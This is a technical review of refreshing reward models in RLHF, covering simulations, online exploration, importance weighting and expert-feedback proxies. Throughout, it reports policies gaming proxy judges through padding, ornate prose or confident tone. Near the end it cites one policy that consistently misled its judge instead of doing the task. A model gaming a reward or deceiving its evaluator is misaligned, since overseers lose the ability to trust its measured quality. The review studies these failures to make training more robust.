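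The AlpacaFarm study did not test a restart from near the peak, and the policies it continued training were already well past their peaks. The results therefore show that an over-optimised policy is hard to repair, as an experiment with expert feedback on short stories and research plans also found. They leave open whether continuing is a mistake for a policy stopped in time. Restarting from the beginning is safer when developers can't tell where the peak was, but it discards what the policy had learned and limits how far it can improve.

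### What the average scores hide

Over the four rounds, the average proxy and gold rewards moved closer together. But two reward models can agree on average and still disagree about which outputs are exceptional, and the highest-scoring outputs influence training most. The researchers therefore also compared the full distributions of scores, using a statistic called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD).

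They first rescaled both models' scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a difference in units would not count as disagreement. The MMD then compares how similar scores are within each model and across the two:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,g)]$$

Here *p* and *p′* are two scores drawn at random from the proxy, and *g* and *g′* are two from the gold model. The function *k* measures how similar two scores are. It equals 1 when they are identical and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. If the proxy and gold scores have the same distribution, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

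Suppose the proxy scores half the answers 1 and the other half −1, while the gold model scores 90% of them ⅓ and the remaining 10% −3. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the proxy's scores don't reflect that most answers are decent and a few are terrible. With *k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−(*a* − *b*)²/2) for scores *a* and *b*, the squared MMD is 0.28.

In the study, the MMD was lowest while the policy's answers resembled those in the training labels. It rose in every round as the policy moved further away, most steeply in the first. Refreshing therefore extended the range over which the reward model was reliable, but the model remained unreliable beyond that range. Looking only at the averages would have made the improvement seem more complete than it was.

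The MMD doesn't measure whether the two models give high scores to the *same* answers, so a proxy that ranked every answer in exactly the wrong order could have an MMD of zero. It also failed to identify the best way of choosing labels. Reward models trained on only the latest labels had a consistently low MMD in the final round, but they produced worse policies than reward models trained on all the labels.

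### Comparison with the log *k* prediction

Gao and colleagues had predicted that using *k* reward models in turn would raise the gold reward by β*d* log *k*. By this formula, the second reward model adds 0.69β*d*, the third 0.41β*d* and the fourth 0.29β*d*. Gains also shrank in the simulation and began to level off after three rounds, while a gap remained between proxy and gold. Four rounds are too few to distinguish slow logarithmic growth from a real ceiling.

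The resemblance only weakly supports the formula, because the formula describes a policy that keeps moving away from its starting point, but the most successful policies in the simulation went back to the start every round. If α and β had stayed constant, as Gao and colleagues assumed, each round would have repeated the first one's curve and refreshing would not have helped. The gains must have come from changes in the curve as the reward models learned from more labels and more heavily optimised answers.

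The continued policies are closer to what the formula describes, and they did badly, partly because each round was too long. With the illustrative values used earlier, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, any round longer than about 20 units of *d* lowers the gold reward overall. Four rounds of 29.6 units would take it to about −4.6.

The continued policies got worse when a new reward model took over, although the formula implies that the gold reward starts to rise again immediately, however badly the previous stage ended. The formula treats every stage as a fresh start, so it leaves out the loss of variety that a policy carries from one stage into the next.

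Another body of theory, on predictions that change what they predict, gives conditions under which repeated refreshing would converge on a reward model that one more refresh would leave unchanged. A small change in the reward model must cause only a small change in the policy's outputs. The AlpacaFarm researchers point out that PPO generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in the reward can lead to a very different policy. They therefore had no guarantee that further rounds would converge.

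### Small reward models and an incorruptible judge

The models in this simulation were tiny by the standards of 2026. Larger reward models are usually harder to over-optimise, so a developer with a much larger one might gain less from each refresh, or might be able to wait longer between refreshes. If a reward model is too small for its task, refreshing can even reinforce the errors it should correct.

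*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a simulation in which a policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space where the true reward had a single sharp peak. The reward model was a small neural network that kept learning from the 50 most recent points. The policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away from it. The drift was particularly likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger network often fixed much of the problem. A reward model that can't fit everything fits what the policy is currently producing, so the policy's exploits partly determine where the next errors will be.

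Gauthier and colleagues propose a correction based on how the latest refit changed each score. If refitting lowered an answer's score from 5 to 4, the answer is probably still overrated, so the policy should treat it as worth less than 4. They tried a version on a 1-billion-parameter language model. On 817 questions, another language model preferred the corrected policy's answer 242 times and the ordinary refreshed policy's 201 times, with 374 ties. The advantage is small, and no people judged the answers.

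Their small experiment also kept training the same policy throughout and discarded old data, the two choices that did worst in the AlpacaFarm study. This may be why refreshing looks so much less effective in their experiment than in the AlpacaFarm study.

The gold model in the AlpacaFarm study made refreshing easier than it would be with people. Its preferences did not shift with fatigue or changing taste, and a confident tone could not make its labels wrong, because its preferences were correct by definition. Only the policy's outputs drifted, and there were no mistaken labels like those from Ziegler's raters, who rewarded copying.

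A smaller network can also probably learn a large neural network's preferences more easily than those of a varied group of readers. The answers were to everyday instructions, where taste matters less than in fiction. These advantages make the gap that remained after four rounds more significant, since neither errors by the judge nor changes in its preferences could have caused it.

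## How often to refresh: one batch, periodic or continuous labels

In the AlpacaFarm simulation, policies trained for 6,000 steps between refreshes and were often well past their peak when the next reward model arrived. Shorter intervals should catch over-optimisation earlier. At the extreme, developers would update the reward model after every small batch of labels, so that it and the policy change together. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared this arrangement with slower ones.

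### Four ways to spend 200,000 labels

The policy was a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters, trained on demonstrations but not on preferences. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback simulated the human raters. For each pair of answers, it used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn its two scores into each answer's probability of winning, then drew the winner at random according to those probabilities. It therefore sometimes picked the answer it scored lower, as a person might, whereas Gao's simulated rater always picked the higher-scoring one. Each of the 200,000 training prompts was used for one comparison, in batches of 64.

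In the *offline* schedule, the simulated rater compares only answers from the starting policy. The researchers fit one reward model to these labels and optimise the policy against it. In the *periodic* schedule, after every 400 batches (25,600 labels), they fit a new reward model to all the labels so far and train a new policy from the original starting point. That policy then generates the answers for the next round of labels. Keeping all the labels and restarting the policy also worked best in the AlpacaFarm study.

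In the *online* schedule, the reward model and the policy both learn from each batch of 64 before the next batch, and neither restarts from scratch. The last schedule, *information-directed exploration*, differs from the online one only in how it chooses which answers the rater compares.

The 200,000 labels make 3,125 batches, or 7.8 periods of 400 batches, so the periodic schedule has about eight rounds of labelling and refitting. The first round covers only the starting policy's answers, so the other seven are refreshes. The online schedule updates the reward model 3,125 times.

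Asghari and colleagues measured success on 1,000 unseen prompts by averaging the simulated rater's probability of preferring the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's. They plot these win rates but don't state the values. The other three schedules all did much better than the offline one, and information-directed exploration did best. It needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline policy trained on 200,000, a point it reached before the periodic schedule would have made its first refresh. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, periodic and plain online training helped but did not close the gap.

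The schedules differed in more than the timing of labels. For each prompt, the online policy wrote sixteen answers and learned from the two that the reward model scored highest and lowest, while the offline and periodic policies learned from random pairs. The online versions also needed an extra term in the update to keep from collapsing.

However, the offline policy benefited from comparisons that were not counted as labels. The researchers saved about twenty versions of it during training and kept the one with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts, which took about 20,000 further comparisons by the simulated rater. Keeping only the best version also means that the offline results leave out most of the damage from over-optimisation.

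Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the rater's choices, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline training but far worse than the online version with a reward model, probably because a reward model can use the rater's choices to score answers the rater never saw. For every 64 comparisons, the reward model scored 2,048 answers, of which the rater had seen 128.

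### Why continuous training collapsed

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse. Developers could go back to a version from before the collapse or delay the collapse with a lower learning rate, but in the DeepMind experiments a small change to the update produced better policies than either remedy.

The policy learns from each pair in both orders. For an answer *Y* compared with *Y′*, the strength of the update is

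$$P(Y \text{ beats } Y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where ε is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an *affirmative nudge*. Suppose the reward model gives *Y* a 70% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the update raises the log probability of *Y* with a strength of 0.2 and lowers that of *Y′* with the same strength. If ε is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, the strengths become 0.25 and 0.15, so encouragement outweighs discouragement.

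Asghari and colleagues do not explain the collapse, but studies of related algorithms suggest a mechanism. The push to raise a word's probability weakens as the probability nears its maximum of 1, but the push to lower it has no such limit, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* notes that training on a fixed set of texts with only penalties can destroy a model for this reason. According to *R³L* (2026), the lost probability spreads over the whole vocabulary unless it goes to some good answer, and the policy's output becomes more random. In the AlpacaFarm study, however, the continued policies' outputs had become too alike.

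The danger is greatest in *off-policy* training, where the policy learns from texts in different proportions than it would have written them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. As training became more off-policy, accuracy under the basic reinforcement learning algorithm fell substantially. The paper attributes this to how the algorithm handles penalised answers.

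The nudge would have no average effect if the policy learned from unselected samples of its own output. The average of ∇log π(*y*) over such samples is zero, because probabilities add up to 1 and raising one has to lower others. But the DeepMind team sampled answers from only the five most likely tokens (word fragments) at each step. With this sampling, the nudge adds ε∇log π(*S*) on average, where *S* is the set of five tokens, so it keeps raising their combined probability. This would counteract the spread of probability over the rest of the vocabulary. Selecting the best and worst of sixteen answers also makes the training off-policy, and it complicates this calculation.

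In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove a compatible result for training on a fixed set of texts with a KL penalty. Adding a constant to every update amounts to shifting the *baseline*, the reward that counts as neither good nor bad, and this shift can make the policy cautious about outputs that the data barely cover.

The nudge should also be small, because if ε were ½ or more, no answer would ever be discouraged. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested rewards of that kind on an arithmetic puzzle. They were the most stable for training on fixed data but the least stable for online training, where rewards that balanced praise and penalties worked best.

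A weak reward model may also contribute to some collapses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, reports RLHF runs that collapsed early. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable even without the team's stabilising techniques.

### Asking about the least certain comparisons

A rater's time is most useful on comparisons whose outcome the reward model cannot predict. But a prediction of 50% can mean either that readers are evenly split between two poems, in which case one more label adds little, or that readers prefer one poem and the model has not learned which.

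Information-directed exploration separates these cases with an ensemble of 100 small networks that all use the same 9-billion-parameter model to process the text. Each adds its own fixed random network to a trained one, which keeps their predictions different until training on the labels brings them closer. If all 100 give the first poem a 50% chance, the variance of their predictions is zero. If half give it 10% and half give it 90%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16. For each prompt, the policy writes sixteen answers, which form 120 pairs, and the rater judges the pair with the highest variance.

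One prompt asked whether a remark about water in food was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral", which disagree about the sentiment, so a rater's choice between them shows which answer the rater thinks is right.

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had already found that a reward model needs far fewer comparisons when its uncertainty guides which ones the rater sees. They trained only the reward model and kept the policy fixed. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier studies of this kind reduced the number of comparisons needed by a factor of two to five.

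Choosing pairs by the variance between networks can miss exploits, because an exploit relies on an error in the reward model, and the model may make that error with confidence. If all 100 networks overrate poems that end with an ocean in the fish's heart, the variance is low and the rater is unlikely to see the pair that would correct them. These networks share one language model, so they are likely to share mistakes, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with reward models from the same pretraining.

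### How the thousand-fold figure arises

Asghari and colleagues project that information-directed exploration with a million labels would match offline training with a billion. This thousand-fold gain is an extrapolation. To obtain it, they fitted a curve to the win rates of each schedule:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here *n* is the number of labels, and *a* and *b* are constants that differ between schedules. If both curves have this form, the gain in efficiency is proportional to a power of *n*. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a thousand-fold gain at a million imply a power of about 1.18. By the same formula, the gain at 200,000 labels would be about 150-fold, making them equivalent to about 30 million offline labels.

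The experiments measured only the roughly tenfold gain. The largest offline run used 200,000 labels, and the thousandfold estimate extends the offline curve to a billion, 5,000 times as many. The formula also lets both win rates approach 100%, which is possible only if the simulated rater scores some answers infinitely higher than others. Both curves must therefore level off below 100%. If the offline curve levels off first, the true gain will be larger than a thousandfold, and if the other does, it will be smaller.

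### New judgements or a better match

Labels on the current policy's outputs supply new information about what raters like and shift the reward model's training data towards the texts it now has to score. If that shift alone were enough, developers could refresh the reward model without raters.

Ackermann and colleagues' reweighting of old pairs, known as *importance weighting*, attempts this. Suppose 10% of the starting policy's goldfish poems were long and 90% of the current policy's are. A pair of long poems then gets a weight of 81, a pair of short ones a weight of 1/81, and a mixed pair a weight of 1. Among 10,000 old pairs, about 100 contain two long poems. After weighting, they make up 81% of the total weight, the same as their share of the current policy's pairs.

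The drawback is that a few labels now have nearly all the weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², the 10,000 weighted pairs contain about as much information as 150 unweighted ones.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method with policies of 1 to 7 billion parameters and a gold reward model that supplied both the labels and the final scores. They trained in two or three stages, refitting the reward model to the reweighted labels between stages. For comparison, they tried a method that uses current outputs but no new judgements. It samples ten answers to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and labels an answer from the largest group as better than one from another group. The figures are win rates against reference answers.

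| Task and policy | Standard RLHF | Current outputs with invented labels | Old labels reweighted, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs. Current outputs with invented labels did worse than standard RLHF in three of the four cases, so using current outputs helps little if the labels are poor. Reweighting improved every result, which suggests that much of the benefit of a refresh is possible without new judgements.

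That conclusion is weakened by a second change Ackermann and colleagues made at each stage: they measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run test on summaries, standard RLHF won 59.6% of the time and the full method 71.7%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. The DeepMind comparison doesn't have this problem, because all four schedules kept the policy near a moving average of its recent versions.

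The weights were also almost equal. To keep a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 81 into 1.004. Larger powers, up to 0.03, gave no consistent improvement. The new reward model therefore learned from nearly the same data as the old one. It may have helped only because a second fit makes different accidental mistakes, so exploits of the first model stop working. Refitting with exactly equal weights would test this, but the published comparisons do not include that test.

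Each added stage helped less than the one before. In a single run on summaries, the win rate rose from 59.7% with standard RLHF to 68.6% with two stages, 71.7% with three, 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five. Refitting the reward model every 50,000 samples or fewer produced worse policies than refitting it every 100,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect the cause is a network PPO uses to predict the reward, which they reset at each refit and which is inaccurate at first. DeepMind's update has no such network. The best interval therefore depends partly on what developers must rebuild each time, as well as on how quickly the reward model becomes outdated.

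Importance weighting must fail once the old pairs contain nothing like the current outputs, and large weights can make it unreliable well before then. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward model's error that is proportional to the largest weight. The part of the bound that depends directly on the number of labels shrinks only with the square root of that number. If the largest weight rises from 1 to 81, offsetting the increase could therefore take 6,561 (81²) times as many labels.

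This problem is worse for longer texts, because the variance of weights for whole texts typically grows exponentially with the number of tokens, as Cao and colleagues point out. Suppose each token is equally likely to be 10% more or 10% less probable under the current policy than under the old one. The average squared weight is then 7.3 for a 200-token answer and about 21,000 for a 1,000-token story. A method that works for summaries could be too noisy for fiction unless developers flatten the weights so much that they no longer correct anything.

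Reweighting also requires the probability of each text under the policy that wrote it. People wrote the Reddit stories in LitBench, so no such probability exists for them. Reweighting also cannot correct a label that was mistaken or is out of date.

### The rater that supplied the labels also marked the test

In the DeepMind study, the same Gemini-based rater labelled the training pairs and determined the final win rates. A policy that learned to get higher ratings through padding or a confident tone would therefore have a higher win rate even if its answers were no better. A schedule that lets the policy learn the rater's preferences ten times as fast may also speed up its learning of the rater's mistakes by the same factor.

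The study therefore measures how efficiently a policy learns what one rater likes, not whether the policy is gaming that rater. Its separate evidence of quality consists of examples, such as a walking-distance problem that the offline policy got wrong and information-directed exploration got right. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-4.1 nano in place of the gold reward model. The three-stage method won 70.4% of comparisons with the reference summaries, against 57.0% for standard RLHF, but again the same model both provided the labels and judged the results.

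Neither study tested its schedule with human raters. The online schedule would need raters to judge 64 new pairs before each of 3,125 updates, and training would have to pause while they worked. Commercial suppliers deliver labels weekly, and experts who judge stories or research plans need longer for each comparison, so developers who rely on them usually have to refresh at fixed intervals.

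## Expert feedback on short stories and research plans

Developers who cannot refresh more often may try to learn more from each judgement. A rater's choice between two stories carries at most one bit. A written critique also gives reasons, such as a clichéd ending, that may apply to stories the expert never reads. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests whether refreshing with written feedback keeps a policy improving on matters of taste.

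In the first of two tasks, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote stories of about 1,000 words on short topics, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment that could be done in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 played the expert. The roughly 360 proposals came from two training programmes for safety researchers.

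For each output, the expert wrote a critique, deliberated about the score and gave a number from 0 to 100. Its instructions for stories were to demand coherence, dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musing, and accept almost any theme. The scores were somewhat noisy, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points when Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly.

During training, the reward came from a *proxy*, a weaker judge built from the same model as the policy. At first the proxy had only the expert's grading instructions. Each refresh used new expert feedback to change the proxy's prompt or parameters.

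### Performance gap recovered

Ye and Benton report results as the *performance gap recovered*, a measure that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study of strong models learning from weak supervisors. Here it compares a method's improvement with that of a policy trained directly on the expert's scores:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{direct}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

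Direct training raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. A method that raised story scores by 14 points, for example, would recover 14/39, or 36%, of the gain from direct training. For plans, 36% of the gain would be about 6 points.

Stories could still be better than those behind a result of 100%, because that ceiling depends partly on when Ye and Benton stopped direct training. The training took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. When it went on for longer, the policy's outputs became too alike, and they chose the stopping point by hand.

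Without any refresh, training against the proxy recovered 8% of the gap (about 3 points) for stories and 39% (about 7 points) for plans. The expert's scores helped even these runs, because Ye and Benton checked the policy every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before its expert score fell. Using written feedback to improve the policy's instructions, instead of training it, recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% for plans.

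### Stopping when the expert's score falls

Ye and Benton used the expert's score to decide when to refresh the grading prompts in experiments that used the same prompts for every story or every plan. They did not track over-optimisation in experiments with a separate grading prompt for each topic or proposal. For stories, they first sampled from the current policy and collected expert assessments. A Claude model then used ten of these assessments to write a *rubric*, a grading guide meant to correct the differences between the proxy's judgements and the expert's. They generated 20 rubrics, tested each on 800 expert-graded stories, and averaged the proxy's scores under the best three.

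The policy then trained for 50 steps, writing 64 stories at each step, and the expert graded 100 new stories. If the expert's average grade had fallen by at least one standard deviation, another refresh followed. Otherwise, training continued. Ye and Benton checked this often because, like the AlpacaFarm researchers, they found an over-optimised policy hard to repair. A fixed schedule would have been unreliable because runs on identical data began to over-optimise at different points.

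This stopping method uses the expert mostly for measurement. Writing each rubric took ten assessments, but choosing among rubrics took 800, and each check took another 100. A check detects a fall only after it has happened, and the next round continued from the policy as it was at the check.

### Rubrics, examples and fine-tuning

The methods differed greatly in how much of the gap they recovered. "Fewer judgements" in the table means fewer than direct training used.

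| How the proxy learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's instructions only, no refresh | 8% | 39% |
| New rubrics at each refresh | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| New graded examples for each prompt | about 35%, with about 5,000 judgements | no improvement |
| Fine-tuning on written assessments | 80% with 20 times fewer judgements, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

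Rubrics helped mainly in the first round. Three further rounds added little for stories, and the refreshed rubrics for plans did no better than the expert's instructions alone. After 350 steps of policy training, a proxy with a newly written prompt generally agreed with the expert less than a prompted proxy had at the start. In later rounds, it also gave nearly every story close to the maximum score, so the policy could not learn much from its scores.

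The policy gamed the proxy sooner when all prompts shared one set of five graded examples. Ye and Benton also tried choosing the outputs on which the proxy's own scores varied most, and those on which it disagreed most with the expert, but neither method did better than a random choice. In the DeepMind study, choosing uncertain comparisons made each label much more useful, but that study used the labels to train a reward model's parameters. A prompt had room for only five or ten examples, and two prompts written from the same examples could differ more than the selection methods did.

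Ye and Benton fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce the expert's entire written assessment, including the score. Small amounts of this training made the proxy agree less with the expert, so they began with a large batch of assessments of the untrained policy's outputs. In the largest story run, the first batch had 20,000 assessments and each refresh added 10,000. In the smallest, the figures were 3,000 and 1,500. With three refreshes, the totals would be 50,000 and 7,500, which fits the reported reductions in expert assessments if direct training used about 150,000.

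These runs refreshed the proxy at fixed intervals, every 500 or 800 steps for stories and every 250 for plans, rather than when the expert's score fell. Reasonable changes to the interval made little difference. In the smallest story run, the policy wrote 32,000 stories between refreshes, and the expert read 1,500 new ones.

After each refresh, training also continued from the existing policy, an approach that had failed in the AlpacaFarm simulation. Here, the fine-tuned proxies were harder to game, so the policy was usually in better condition at each refresh. Continuing may therefore be safe as long as over-optimisation has not gone far, though the smaller story runs became unstable in later rounds.

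### Reasons and bare scores

To test how much the written reasons mattered, Ye and Benton trained another proxy for stories on the expert's scores alone, using as many expert judgements as in the largest fine-tuning run. Each refresh brought the proxy's scores back into agreement with the expert's, but within 200 steps the policy was over-optimising against it again. The policy took much longer to over-optimise against the proxy trained on full assessments.

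Ye and Benton also tried the opposite, removing the scores and keeping the critiques. The original proxy read each story with the expert's critique and wrote its own assessment. They discarded assessments that mentioned the critique and trained the proxy to produce the rest from the story alone. This recovered about 80% of the gap for stories, as much as training on full assessments with the same number of judgements. The critiques apparently contained nearly all the useful information in the scores.

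Frequent refreshing did not make up for this difference in content. A developer using the score-only proxy would have had to refresh it more often than every 200 steps, while the proxy trained on written assessments could go 500 or more steps without a refresh. The experiment doesn't establish how much refreshing adds for a given number of written judgements, because it never compared several small batches with one large one. For research plans, new rounds of fine-tuning often did not bring the proxy noticeably closer to the expert, so much of the benefit may have come from the first batch.

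The two proxies also differed in that one wrote out an assessment before giving a score, while the other gave a score immediately. In Raychev and colleagues' story experiment, judges that reasoned first usually trained worse policies than judges that gave only a verdict. But training had rewarded the judges that reasoned first only for the right verdict, so they had to find their own reasons for it.

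Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared the two ways of learning to reason. An open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters served as the gold judge, and smaller judges learned from its scores. Policies gamed every judge that scored without reasoning, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though larger ones took longer to game. Policies also gamed judges that, much like Raychev's, had learned to reason by trial and error. When a judge had first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, the policy's gold score kept rising.

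Agreement on a fixed test set was a poor predictor of this. The two kinds of 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.1 and 85.9 on an agreement scale where 100 is perfect. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning reached 89.7 using rubrics written by the gold judge, but policies still gamed it.

A judge that chooses between only two answers can easily be right for bad reasons. If it picks the better story because that story is longer, rewarding the correct verdict reinforces the preference for length. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used human-written critiques to correct this. They trained a second model to list the points that a good critique of each pair should cover, and rewarded the judge for covering those points correctly as well as for choosing the right output.

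They kept the same 60,000 preference labels and varied how many came with a human critique, from none to 12,000. More critiques improved the judge's accuracy and its reasons. On LitBench's Reddit stories, the full method reached 65.7% accuracy with a small judge and 69.6% with a larger one, compared with 63.3% and 66.7% for judges rewarded only for their verdicts. The gain for stories is modest, and a standard method that trains directly on the preference labels reached 69.3% with the larger judge.

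How training uses the critiques also matters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding a judge for writing critiques similar to people's worked better than training it on verdicts alone. When Li and colleagues tested that method, its average accuracy was within about a third of a point of verdict-only training. Training with their own judge also produced a better chat policy than training with the verdict-only judge, but the test lasted only 100 steps and included no refreshes.

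### Advantage correlation

Ye and Benton compared proxies by their *advantage correlation* with the expert. An output's *advantage* is its score minus the average score for outputs to the same prompt. For each prompt *x*, they correlated the expert's advantages with the proxy's, then averaged over prompts:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\text{exp}}\,A_{\text{pr}} \mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\text{exp}} \mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\text{pr}} \mid x]}\right]$$

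A value of 1 means the two judges' advantages rise and fall exactly in proportion, and 0 means they are unrelated. Subtracting the average removes differences between prompts, so if the proxy adds 20 points to every story for a prompt about dragons, the advantages and the training stay the same.

For a small training step, the expected change in the expert's score is roughly proportional to the average product of the two advantages, the numerator of the formula. A positive correlation therefore suggests that training will help at first. Suppose a policy writes four kinds of story equally often:

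| Kind of story | Expert's score | Proxy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | 20 | 10 |
| Plain | 50 | 50 |
| Original | 70 | 70 |
| Ornate | 40 | 80 |

The expert's average is 45 and the correlation is 0.70. As training makes high-scoring stories more common, the incoherent ones disappear first, because both judges give them low scores. If each kind's probability grows exponentially with its proxy score, the expert's average rises to about 51. But the proxy gives ornate stories the highest scores, so they eventually crowd out the rest and the expert's average falls to 40, below the initial 45.

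The correlation falls during training because training removes the differences between stories that the judges agree about. Once only original and ornate stories are left, the judges disagree completely and the correlation is −1. In real training, the policy also begins to write kinds of story that the proxy has not learned to judge. Ye and Benton found that the correlation fell during training, and tended to fall faster for proxies that were easier to game.

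*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this loss of correlation. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on a base policy's outputs, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy brings the true reward below that policy's level. In the example, this happens when the expert's average drops below 45. Ye and Benton's stopping rule is stricter because a large enough fall from the latest level triggers it, even if the policy is still better than before training.

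Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a positive correlation can guarantee improvement if a penalty keeps the policy close enough to the base policy. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. They recommend measuring the distance by χ² divergence instead of KL distance, because χ² divergence grows much faster when rare outputs become much more common. If training raises an output's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the KL distance is only 0.006 nats, but the χ² divergence is about 1. Ye and Benton trained their story policies without this penalty, so the guarantee does not apply to those policies.

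In the example, the expert's average peaks just as the correlation reaches zero. In real runs, however, the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. When Ye and Benton used the small-step approximation to predict the expert's score over a whole run, it predicted gains almost throughout, even while the score was falling. They suggest that some failures are too abrupt for the approximation to predict, such as stories suddenly becoming incoherent or far too long. In one run, the expert's score dropped sharply when the stories grew enormously in length and began switching languages.

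An average can also hide the errors that do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues from theory that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the outputs that the proxy scores highest, such as the ornate stories. Errors elsewhere may not matter. For example, if the proxy gave incoherent stories 30 instead of 10, the correlation would drop from 0.70 to 0.61, but optimisation would still eliminate those stories.

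Some proxy errors even help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that policies can stall for a long time on mediocre outputs that they already write often. A proxy that scores such outputs too harshly can therefore speed up progress. They also devised accuracy measures that count only harmful mistakes. These measures usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but their predictions were still sometimes poor.

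A high correlation at the start also doesn't show how long a proxy will stay accurate. Ye and Benton took the fine-tuned proxies from successive rounds of the story experiment and trained the original policy from scratch against each. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on the policy's early stories, but after several hundred steps those from later rounds agreed better. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap. The first did not, and it had learned only from the untrained policy's stories. This is good evidence that refreshed proxies are more robust, although they had also learned from more assessments.

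### A model in the expert's place

Most runs used a single random seed and none used more than two, although identical runs can differ considerably. Ye and Benton judge the differences between methods to be larger than this variation. That is plausible for the gap between 35% and 80%, but not for the gap between the 35% and 39% recovered on research plans.

A greater limitation is that the expert was a language model and its score was the only measure of success. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the policies whose gold scores rose in their experiment, and found that it consistently misled the gold judge instead of doing the task. Adding a warning about the trick to the judge's instructions did not stop it. The same policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which chose its creative writing over a baseline model's about 90% of the time. Training against a proxy that imitates an expert closely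 enough may teach the policy to exploit the expert's weaknesses.

Ye and Benton's results don't show that their policies did this, but no people compared the stories or plans. An expert that reads one story at a time also misses repetition across stories, which is how direct training eventually went wrong. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), human experts preferred the trained model's research plans to the original model's in 70% of their judgements. That result supports training on written criteria in general, but it isn't evidence for refreshing them.

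A Claude model may also learn another Claude model's taste more easily than a person's, since language models can share tastes that people lack, as in the TIGER experiment. So a proxy could recover the whole gap to Opus 4.5 and still be a poor guide to what alignment researchers value.

The savings still leave a lot of work for people. If a human expert needed 15 minutes to read a story and write a critique, the 7,500 assessments in the smallest fine-tuning run would take 1,875 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work. The 50,000 in the largest would take more than six years.

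## Retraining a reward model on the exploits it missed

Language models can write critiques far more cheaply than experts can. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used such critiques in two ways to correct reward models that had learned from people. Deducting points for each exploit as it appeared during training kept quality high for longer, but retraining the reward model on examples of the exploits did not stop quality from falling.

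### Galactic stories and "Okay" replies

Baldo and colleagues, most of whom work at the health company Sword Health, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks. In the creative writing task, the model wrote short stories, and a LitBench reward model trained on Reddit readers' votes scored them. In the counselling task, it wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' judgements scored the reply. Training ran for 200 steps, with 512 outputs per step, without refreshing the reward model.

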